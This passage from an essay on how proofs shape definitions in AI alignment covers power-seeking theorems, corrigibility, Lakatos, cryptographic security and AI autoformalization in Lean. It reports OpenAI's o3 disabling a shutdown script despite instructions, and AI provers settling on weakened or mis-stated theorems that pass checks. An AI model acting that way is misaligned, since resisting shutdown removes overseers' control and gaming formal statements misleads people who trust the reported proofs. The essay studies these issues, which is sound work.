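The result still depends on what the parameters describe. At the start of the game, the player has five possible actions. Suppose all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If the parameters assign a value to each action, settings that favour a fatal action outnumber the rest by at least four to one, and the player usually dies. If they instead assign values to the outcomes the player could reach later, most settings favour climbing down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and say that retargetability over actions is less worrying, though also less useful. Applying the theorem to a real system requires knowing which kind of retargetability the system's training provides.

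### Counting goals and training one

The largest gap would remain even if the model matched the environment perfectly. Suppose developers train the robot with the standby light to accept shutdown, and they usually succeed. If we ignore the colours, there are again six relabellings. Each of the two that favour being off might then have a probability of 45%, and each of the other four 2.5%. Four of the six relabellings still favour avoiding shutdown, as the theorem requires, but training has only a 10% chance of producing a robot that avoids it.

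Turner and colleagues anticipated this. They note in a footnote to their definition of "most" that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and in their discussion that designers try to specify good reward functions. They suggest it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers and training methods, which the count doesn't cover.

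Thorstad's remaining objection, the *motivational inertness* of relabelling, targets this step. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A conclusion about real systems would require showing that an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have ended up with the rearranged values instead. Thorstad gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He would rob her if the values he places on the two were swapped, but he doesn't think he came close to having the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly increases the chance that he commits one.

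In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to bring training into the theory. They consider all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training and ask what these imply in a new situation. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

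Suppose the agent faces a new choice about shutdown. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent then prefers that state because it can collect the high reward on every visit. The agent never saw either state in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well. If n states can play this role, the agent prefers to avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that don't leave it indifferent, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

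This is an improvement, because it excludes goals that conflict with what the agent learned. But it leaves uncertain which of the remaining goals training will produce, and Krakovna and Kramar assume, as a stated simplification, that each is equally likely. This assumption rules out something a developer would hope for, that a system trained to value honesty and obedience in one setting would tend to carry some of that over to the next.

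Their theorem also assumes that the agent learns a goal and gives enough weight to future rewards. The shutdown state must be new to the agent, and no state it saw in training can be reachable from the new situation, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that was shut down in the same way during training. Rewards also can't be negative. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive −1 once if it shut down but −1 at every step if it carried on, so it would choose to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar call for research on relaxing these assumptions and on how likely they are to hold.

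### Turner's second thoughts

Here, the substitution test for drift means replacing the count of relabellings with the probability that training produces each goal. The proof then fails at the step that pairs reward functions. Every goal that favours shutdown still has a partner that favours avoiding it, but the partner may be far less likely. The definition of "most" therefore makes the proof possible but leaves out how likely training is to produce each goal, which is what matters most for forecasting.

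This looks more like drift than utility indifference or AUP does, though with two qualifications. Nobody knew the probabilities that a more faithful definition would need, so there was no finished alternative to choose instead. Turner and colleagues also stated the limits of their result, including that it did not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. But the title and abstract use the words "tend" and "seek power", and a reader who doesn't reach the definitions will probably take them in their ordinary sense.

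Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), called optimal policies a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents". In October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt happy and proud looking back on the thesis and the 281 theorems he had proved, but that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper, in case it misled people into thinking that optimal policies help to forecast what reinforcement learning will produce. His main complaint was that his papers on power-seeking had treated reward as the agent's goal. In training, reward is a signal that changes the system's behaviour, and the resulting system may not try to get more of it.

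This judgement is too harsh if the work is read as theory. Before 2019, people argued about whether machines would seek power without agreeing on what would count as showing it. The theorems gave them definite claims to dispute. Thorstad could build Dreamland, and the forum reader could add a log, because the model was exact enough to show where each change would make a difference. Tarsney shares many of the critics' doubts but still finds some truth in the idea, and he credits Turner and colleagues with the closest precedent for his own definitions.

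None of this settles whether the risk is real, since a weak proof of a claim is not evidence against it. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about. The evidence has to come from how trained systems behave, and so far it is mixed. Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible reasons, which shows that it understood the moral problem but doesn't show what it would do when acting on its own. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon switch off their computer. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled the script, in a few cases even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The model did avoid shutdown,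 but it may only have learned to finish its tasks, and disabling the script is far from trying to gain power over people.

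## The case for letting theorems guide definitions

Proofs can also expose bad definitions. Soares and colleagues learned from Theorem 6, a result about their own formula, that an indifferent agent gives up nothing to keep its shutdown button useful. Someone who wants theorems to help choose definitions can build on examples like this:

1. Informal concepts are often confused. People apply one word to different things, or hold beliefs about it that can't all be true.
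2. Attempts at proof show where the confusion lies, because a proof has to deal with every case that the definition admits.
3. A definition that people have revised after failed proofs, and that survives further attempts, improves on the original idea.
4. Therefore, the success or failure of proofs should influence which definition researchers choose.

Carnap's two senses of "confirms" support the first premise, and Theorem 6 supports the second. The third is more doubtful, since a definition may survive either because it fits the concept or because it leaves out the cases that would have caused trouble.

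### Lakatos's polyhedra

The classic study of definitions changing under the pressure of proof is a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, has a teacher and pupils discuss a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. If a solid with flat faces has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof:

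1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. The total again stays the same, and the last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

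Then the counterexamples arrive.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Nowhere |
| Picture frame with diagonal joints at the corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Step 1: the surface won't stretch flat |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Step 2: a diagonal across the ring-shaped face doesn't divide it |

One response is to insist that a picture frame was never a polyhedron and to rewrite the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*, and Campbell, in *Grappling with Monsters*, describes it as the most common defence. A more cautious response is to restrict the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for these, but *Euler’s theorem under the microscope* points out that the restriction also excludes other solids that satisfy it, such as an L-shaped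 block.

People can also save the formula by describing a counterexample differently. The small stellated dodecahedron, a spiky solid, has a total of −6 if we count its faces as 12 stars. If we count only the visible triangles as faces, it has 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 corners, and the total is 2. The solid is the same in both cases, so this is another example of representation dependence.

Lakatos preferred *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and making it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame leads to the condition that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed, and the stacked cubes lead to the condition that every diagonal divides its face in two. Sometimes a counterexample refutes the conclusion without contradicting any stated step. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that the proof must then contain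 a hidden assumption, which the mathematician has to find and add to the theorem as a condition.

The revised theorem covers fewer solids than the original guess, but mathematicians learned from the ones it left out. They later proved the more general law that a surface with g holes through it has V − E + F = 2 − 2g, as long as no face is ring-shaped. The frame, which had looked like a nuisance, is the case with one hole, so its total is 0.

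### When a change of definition is progress

Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation can exclude exactly the same cases, so the new definition alone doesn't show which of them happened. The test is whether the mathematician can explain why the excluded cases fail, and whether she keeps telling people that she has excluded them. Orseau and Armstrong pass, because they explained why their proof needs the agent to ignore the stop button occasionally, and they stated this in the theorem. Armstrong's 2016 forum post is closer to monster-barring. It gave "corrigibility" a narrower meaning, under which an agent that builds machines with no stop function is no longer a counterexample.

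Even a definition that begins as monster-barring can turn out well. The pupils eventually call a solid "Eulerian" if it satisfies V − E + F = 2, which makes the formula true of Eulerian solids by definition. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the polyhedra this word picks out, those that can be deformed into a sphere, were worth naming. It also quotes with approval a pupil's remark that a rational person need not worry when the problems and properties central to a field change.

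That is reasonable in geometry, where nobody depended on the old meaning of "polyhedron". But a developer who wants to know if she can switch off an AI system can't replace that question with a more interesting one. For her, changing the definition is progress only if it helps answer her original question, and somebody still has to solve the cases the new definition excludes.

### Wentworth's "True Names"

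The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks a few definitions hold up even when someone tries hard to exploit them. In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, he imagines early twentieth-century engineers who must make sure that a signal the enemy can see contains no information about a secret message. They measure information by the square of the correlation coefficient, which is simple to calculate and has sensible properties. They reduce the correlation to zero, but the enemy still reads the messages.

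For example, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the visible signal is Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, because the positive and negative values of X cancel. But an enemy who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and one who sees Y = 1 can rule out X = 0.

Claude Shannon's *mutual information* doesn't have this flaw. It is the average number of bits needed to communicate X, minus the average number needed if the receiver already knows Y. Here, the first number is 1.58 and the second is 0.67, so the signal leaks 0.92 bits. If the mutual information is zero, X and Y are independent, so no analysis of Y can reveal anything about X.

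*Why Agent Foundations?*, another of Wentworth's posts, calls such a definition a "True Name". He wants True Names for ideas like "goal", "agent" and "corrigibility", because a powerful optimizer will find any gap between a rough definition and the concept. To test a definition, he would prove, and confirm by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Theorems then become a test of a definition's faithfulness instead of a reason to sacrifice it. Theorem 6 shows that utility indifference fails this test.

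Uniqueness theorems provide weaker support. *Information loss and entropy* (Cook, 2021) describes a proof that Shannon's entropy gives the only measure of lost information that composes well, mixes well and is robust. "Composes well" means that the loss from two processes in a row is the sum of their losses. But Shapley values have a uniqueness theorem too, and it didn't make them a good guide to which features to change. Unlike Shapley values used as explanations, mutual information directly measures what people wanted to know, which for the engineers was what an enemy could learn.

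Readers of *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device. Two independent coins flipped three times each might both come up heads, heads, tails, which would falsely suggest a connection. Wentworth answered that small errors do little harm if they stay small everywhere. If a proxy is always within 1 unit of true utility, an agent that maximizes the proxy loses at most 2 units. A proxy is dangerous when it is accurate in familiar cases but very wrong elsewhere.

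Another reader distinguished two ways a secure device can fail. Its designers may overlook what an enemy could do with a known signal, or they may not know about a signal at all, such as the vibration of the electronics. A True Name protects them only against the first mistake. That seems right, and it limits what Wentworth's argument can establish, because several of the alignment failures were of the second kind. A better measure of the agent's attainable utility, for example, would not have led Turner to watch what a helper robot could do.

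### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, gives theorems a larger role. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out her programme for a general mathematical theory of agents. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Petillo that she starts from an informal description of a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this description into a fully formal definition and study what follows from it.

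Kosoy expects a safety proof for an AI system to reduce the problem to checking the proof's assumptions, which is easier than checking a chain of informal steps that may each contain a hidden mistake. She doesn't expect the proof to make anyone certain that the system is safe. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password.

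Her rule for choosing definitions is to start with plausible assumptions and try to build a theory from them. She counts the theory's richness, connections with other fields, explanatory power and practical usefulness each as evidence that the assumptions were good. This is close to Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness. She defends expected utility in this way. She thinks Savage's theorem gives it some support, but that the large body of work built on it gives more, and that critics who attack single axioms overlook this.

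A rich theory is weak evidence that a definition is faithful to its concept, though, because a convenient definition will produce one either way. The enormous literature on Shapley values, for example, is weak evidence that they are faithful. Explanatory power and practical use are better evidence because they depend on how the world behaves. Single axioms also sometimes matter a great deal, as completeness does in Thornley's Second Theorem.

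Kosoy's treatment of *traps*, or irreversible changes, shows her method at its best. Learning theorists like to prove that an agent has small *regret*, which is the reward it loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever button it presses, it gets 0 forever in one of the two possible environments, so no algorithm can guarantee small regret. Many theorists avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to where it was.

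Assuming that the environment has no traps would be disastrous for alignment, because it excludes cases such as broken vases and disabled off switches. Kosoy writes that the assumption is obviously false of the real world. She keeps traps, which Lakatos would call "monsters" (troublesome counterexamples), among the main problems her theory has to solve.

### Variables outside the model

Cinera argues in the forum post *A Brief Case for Theorems* that powerful AI systems need unusually strong evidence of safety. That evidence must still hold when the systems become more capable, meet unfamiliar situations and build successors. Test results from today's systems may not carry over, while a theorem holds wherever its conditions are met. Cinera adds that theorems matter less if AI develops slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

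In the LessWrong discussion of this argument, a reader replied that a theorem constrains the variables in the model, but other variables may matter more in reality. He imagined a team with a computer-checked proof that their training method produces a corrigible system. The proof treats training as a smooth process, but real training happens in steps, and at one critical point a step takes the system in the wrong direction.

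Training that provably converges when it moves continuously can diverge when a program runs it in discrete steps. Suppose training should find the x that minimizes x². If x moves continuously downhill, it provably approaches 0 from any starting point. A real program instead subtracts some multiple of the slope, 2x, at each step. If the multiple is 1.1, each step replaces x with −1.2x. Starting from 1, x becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and gets farther from 0 every time.

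Cinera answered that this is just theorem-proving done badly, and that researchers should begin with a few conditions that clearly hold in the real world, test the results, and only then build further. This deals with the example, since one can prove that the steps converge if the multiple is between 0 and 1, but stating conditions carefully won't reveal variables that nobody has thought of.

Sceptics of Cinera's post also asked where formal proofs had ever made anything secure. One doubted proofs had done much for crash safety or nuclear launch codes, and another thought proofs about deep learning had mostly failed. Defenders mentioned aircraft and trains, but their best example was cryptography.

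### Provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have revised their definitions alongside their theorems for more than forty years, so their field is a good test of the three premises. Wentworth's ideal of zero mutual information was one of the field's first definitions of secrecy. In 1949 Shannon proved that meeting it requires a secret key at least as long as the message, which is usually impractical. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key, can't meet it at all, because the public key and the encrypted message together determine the original message, even if computing that message would take longer than the age of the universe.

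In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of secure encryption for attackers with limited computing power. Encryption is *semantically secure* if whatever such an attacker can work out about a message from its encrypted form, she could have worked out almost as well without it. This is close to what people mean by secrecy, but it is awkward to use in proofs. Goldwasser and Micali also had a second definition that is easier to use. The attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one, and the scheme is secure if her chance of guessing which one is at most barely better than even. They proved that any scheme that meets the second definition is also semantically secure.

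This result is the best support cryptography offers for letting theorems guide definitions. Researchers can work with the convenient definition because a theorem connects it to the faithful one. The result also exposed a confusion among the many people who had thought encryption was secure if nobody could recover the message. If a scheme always encrypts "yes" in the same way, anyone with the public key can encrypt "yes" and "no" and see which ciphertext matches a secret vote.

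These definitions assumed an attacker who only listens. By 1991 theorists had stronger ones, in which the attacker can also submit encrypted messages and see them decrypted. Many engineers thought this gave the attacker too much power until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers' error messages revealed enough for an attacker to decrypt a recorded session key with about a million queries.

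In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre studied the encryption in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers, and proved several modified versions of it secure against active attackers. Their definition of security treated each encrypted packet as arriving whole, but on a real network packets arrive in pieces, and the receiver decrypts the first piece to find out how long the packet is.

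Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson exploited this in 2009. Their attacker takes an encrypted block she wants to read, sends it as the start of a new packet, and adds bytes until the receiver reports an error. From the number of bytes, she learns what the receiver read in the length field, which reveals 32 bits of the secret block. Against the widely used OpenSSH program, this worked about once in 262,000 attempts. The attack also applied to one of the versions with a security proof.

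The 2002 theorem was still true, but its definition had left out attackers' ability to deliver packets in pieces. In 2010 Paterson and Watson added this ability to the definition and proved that a different version of SSH met the stronger definition.

### Koblitz and Menezes against the cryptographers

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had been criticizing the field since 2004, when they circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They argued that the language of theorem and proof often misleads people about how secure a system is. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a hard mathematical problem, but perhaps much more slowly. Suppose solving the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the proof turns an attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long. The theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which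 an ordinary computer can manage.

Proofs can also make designers overconfident. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, an improvement on an older method for two parties to agree on a secret key. He believed his security proof made it safe to drop the older method's check on the other party's public key. Menezes found an error in the proof and showed that without the check, an attacker could in some cases recover a victim's long-term private key.

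Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, answered Koblitz and Menezes in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, accusing them of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding 25 years of research. Defenders of the field generally hold that a conditional proof is far better than a designer's intuition, and that a faulty proof should be replaced with a correct one.

The SSH case supports the defenders' view that exact definitions are valuable. After the attack, researchers could find the false assumption because the 2002 definition stated what an attacker could submit. But the critics were right that "provably secure" suggests more than such theorems establish, and HMQV shows that the difference can lead a good cryptographer to remove a safeguard.

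### What the attackers contributed

Cryptography supports the first two premises well. It supports the third only with an addition, because the SSH definition still needed to change after it had been used in a proof. Attackers showed that the definition was unfaithful. Such an attack is hard to dispute, since everyone agrees that a system has failed if a stranger can read its messages.

Alignment theory has had very little of this. Armstrong attacked Turner's impact measure with an imaginary robot, and a forum user's toy problem led Harms to find the flaw in his formula. Both attacks were useful, but they depended on someone taking an interest, and nobody had a working system to break. People can also dispute whether an imagined case is a failure at all, as Turner and his readers did over who is responsible for a helper's actions.

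AI companies face real attackers, who try to trick language models into ignoring their safeguards. *A perspective on AI safety*, which takes a cryptographer's view, observes that defences against such tricks often look convincing until someone adapts an attack to them. But most of these defences are not based on a formal definition that researchers could strengthen after a failure. Corrigibility and low impact do have formal definitions, but hardly any deployed systems are built to satisfy them.

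This lack of attackers is more serious if, as Cinera argues, theorems are most valuable when people will get few chances to learn from failure. In that situation, the theorems' definitions will also have had the least testing, and the first capable attacker might be the AI system itself.

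## When an AI system writes both the statement and the proof

Cryptographers found out that a definition was wrong when somebody broke a system that relied on it. Mathematicians have a different safeguard in proof assistants such as Lean, but Lean checks only the reasoning. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. People used to do this more or less as a by-product of writing the formal proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, and people who spend that long with a set of definitions have many chances to notice a bad one.

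*Autoformalization* is the use of an AI system to translate ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that it became a practical reality in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had produced in 11 days. Nobody is going to read the proof's 13 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on Lean checking the proof and on people judging whether the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem.

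### What Lean guarantees

Lean guarantees that a statement follows from the axioms and definitions, whoever or whatever wrote the proof, but only if Lean itself is free of errors and somebody runs the check. In 2026, Lean's developers had to deal with a bug of the kind that can let a false statement through. Running the check can require a powerful computer. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that his own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

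None of this shows that the formal statement means what its author intended. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) distinguish two expectations of a formal proof, that it represent the original theorem adequately and that its steps follow those of the original argument. Only the first matters to someone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true. They recall an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The definition of "prime" contained a mistake, so no number satisfied it. The proof was still valid, because any claim about all primes is true if there are no primes.

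### From a claim to a checked proof

An AI system takes roughly five steps to get from an informal claim to a checked proof, and meaning can be lost at nearly all of them.

1. Someone states the claim in ordinary language. The words may already differ from what they had in mind.
2. The system looks up formal definitions of the terms. Lean's main library, mathlib, contains more than 100,000. If one is missing, the system has to write it.
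3. The system writes the formal statement, and Lean compiles it. Compiling shows only that the statement is well formed, for instance that it doesn't add a number to a triangle. The statement may still be false or trivial.
4. The system searches for a proof, and Lean checks it.
5. Someone describes the theorem in ordinary language again, and may describe more than Lean checked.

Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than two centuries. A faithful Lean statement is short:

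```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

This says that for any natural number n that is greater than 2 and even, there are numbers p and q such that p is prime, q is prime, and p + q = n. Now replace the last "and" (∧) with "implies" (→):

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n :=
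  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

In the new version, there must be numbers p and q that add up to n *if they are both prime*. Zero isn't prime, so p = q = 0 satisfies this, and the last line is a complete proof. The theorem is still called "goldbach" and differs from the faithful version by a single symbol.

Other slips change the same statement in different ways:

| Mistake | What the formal statement says | Result |
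|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Every number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | False, since 11 isn't |
| Boundary case | Every even number is the sum of two primes | False, since 0 and 2 aren't |
| Changed quantifier | There are infinitely many even numbers that are sums of two primes | Easy: double any prime |
| Vacuous assumption | Some p and q add up to n if they are both prime | Trivial: use zeros |
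| Trivially satisfied definition | The original wording, with "prime" defined as "greater than 1" | Trivial: n = 2 + (n − 2) |

The first two mistakes do little harm if someone goes on to look for a proof, because a false statement has no proof. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This statement compiles, but a = b = c = 0 refutes it because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. The last three mistakes are more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof and the file will look like a success.

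People can misdescribe a formal theorem even when the theorem is a good one. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper's title will naturally assume that Lean checked the result in the title.

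This is avoidable. On Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, one entry describes a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The entry states that its theorem is weaker than a benchmark's version of the same result. The theorem shows that the number of pairs can exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for every constant C, whereas the benchmark's version requires an improvement by a fixed power of n, which grows faster.

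### Checking the statement by hand

In *Asking the Right Question*, Stanford researcher Brando Miranda (2026) proposes that software should check the proof and a human should check the statement. He sees this division of labour as good news for people who supervise AI systems. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the statement fits on one line, and reading it takes far less work than checking the proof. He adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all, presumably because it gives people false confidence.

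The proposal works well for Fermat's Last Theorem because everything in the statement is in mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked. Other statements are much longer, counting the definitions they depend on. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents an even larger example, a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines from the company Axiom. The theorem says that every finite simple group, a basic building block of symmetry, belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions needed to read the statement, including those of most of the sporadic groups. As of November 2026, Buzzard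 had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom had managed to prove the theorem.

Although it sounds circular, a successful proof is good evidence against errors that make a statement too strong, but almost none against errors that make it too weak. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But if the code defined one of the families to include groups that don't belong there, the theorem would become easier to prove.

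### How often translations go wrong

People often make mistakes when they write formal statements, even in benchmarks used to test AI systems. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found and corrected 118 errors among the 371 problems of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, an error rate of 31.8%. It also reports at least 58 errors among the 672 statements of PutnamBench, which consists of problems from a university competition, a rate of 8.6%. The people who wrote these statements had no obvious reason to make them easy to prove, but they still made errors because translating mathematics into a formal language is hard.

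How often AI systems translate statements correctly depends heavily on the subject and on who or what judges the result. In August 2025, the developers of a specialized language model, StepFun-Formalizer, reported that its first attempt matched a human-written reference for 40.5% of problems in the FormalMATH-Lite benchmark and 26.7% in ProverBench. An automatic procedure checked for a match by trying to prove the two statements equivalent. It misses some correct translations, so the model's accuracy was probably higher. For Euclidean geometry, Min and colleagues put the best method in 2026 at 71.4%, provided that humans have already formalized the underlying definitions. The remaining 28.6% would include any statements that failed to compile, so the share that compiled but were wrong may be smaller.

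By the end of 2026 the strongest systems have formalized whole textbooks, so these figures are a poor guide to what they can do. The figures also leave out the hardest part of the job, which is choosing the axioms and definitions of a new subject. Min and colleagues write that they know of no method that attempts these lower layers. There is also no completely reliable way to automate the judging, because the only sound tests reject too many good translations. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a public collection of research papers that AI systems have translated into Lean, comes with a warning that Lean has checked the code but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

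### Why proved statements tend to be too weak

An AI system that mistranslates a claim can produce the same file as one that searches for an easy theorem. Suppose a system translates 100 claims into Lean. It gets 80 right, makes 10 too weak, and makes 10 too strong, so that they are false. It then finds proofs for 30% of the faithful statements, 90% of the weak ones and none of the false ones. That gives 24 proofs of faithful statements and 9 of weak ones. More than a quarter of the proved theorems are therefore weaker than the claims they were meant to express, though only a tenth of the translations were too weak.

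The proportion of mistakes rises when the claims are harder. Suppose the system can prove only 5% of the faithful statements. It then has 4 proofs of faithful statements and 9 of unfaithful ones, so 69% of its apparent successes are mistakes. The translator in this example is not designed to weaken statements, and its errors are as likely to make a statement too strong as too weak. Mistakes still build up among the successes because the search for proofs succeeds more often on statements that are too weak.

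Repeated attempts also raise the chance of ending up with a statement that is too weak. If each new translation of a claim has an independent 10% chance of being too weak, the chance that at least one of ten is too weak is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system that keeps rewriting its statement until it can prove one will often end up with a weak statement, even if it isn't biased toward them. Much the same happens when a researcher tries one definition after another and keeps the first that yields a theorem.

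An AI system might also have learned to prefer weak statements because they are easier to prove. That would be drift in the full sense, because ease of proof would be determining the definition. Showing this would require comparing the statements a system writes when it needs a proof with those it writes when it doesn't, since a weak statement alone could have either explanation.

### Erdős problem 124

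Paul Erdős left many hundreds of open mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician working with the company Harmonic, used its AI system Aristotle to solve Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a forum for Lean users, whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone went crazy.

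The problem concerns numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 when written in some base. In base 3, for instance, these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 and so on, the sums of distinct powers of 3. Choose several different bases d₁, d₂, …, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1, using at most one number from each base. Bases 3, 4 and 7 satisfy the condition, because 1/(3−1) + 1/(4−1) + 1/(7−1) = 1. For example, 25 = 12 + 5 + 8, where 12 is 110 in base 3, 5 is 11 in base 4, and 8 is 11 in base 7.

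Put this way, the problem has a short, easy proof. Suppose we list all the powers of all the bases in order of size, including the 1 that each base contributes. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of different entries in a list starting with 1 if no entry is larger than 1 plus the sum of all earlier entries. Let a be the next entry on the list. For each base d, the earlier powers are 1, d, d², …, dᵉ⁻¹, where dᵉ is at least a. They add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, these sums total at least a − 1, so a is at most 1 plus the sum of all earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

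But Erdős had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. In that version, each number taken from base d must be divisible by dᵏ for some fixed k of at least 1, which rules out the smallest powers, including the 1s. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, nothing adds up to 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, and Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. One has to show that the gaps eventually stop. The bases must also have no common factor, since multiples of 3, for example, only add up to multiples of 3.

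Erdős left this restriction out when he repeated the problem in two collections in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, but that nobody had noticed this until Alexeev tried Aristotle on it. Bloom told the Lean forum that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had asked, though it was the easier of the two versions. He speculated that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a collection of formally stated conjectures, now has separate Lean statements for the two versions and marks the easier one as solved.

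The hard question was lost almost thirty years before anybody ran Aristotle, because what Erdős wrote differed from what he probably meant. Bloom's website stated the easy version, and Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to a slightly stronger form of it. The AI system therefore didn't dodge the hard question, at least not by choice, though the discussion is sometimes read that way.

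Selection still played a part, because a prover run on hundreds of problems will solve the accidentally easy ones first, and those make the news. Tao, in a longer version of his remark on Hacker News, described misstated problems as a new kind of "low-hanging fruit" for automated tools. In another case, problem 480, the error was in the Lean statement itself, and the mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting it.

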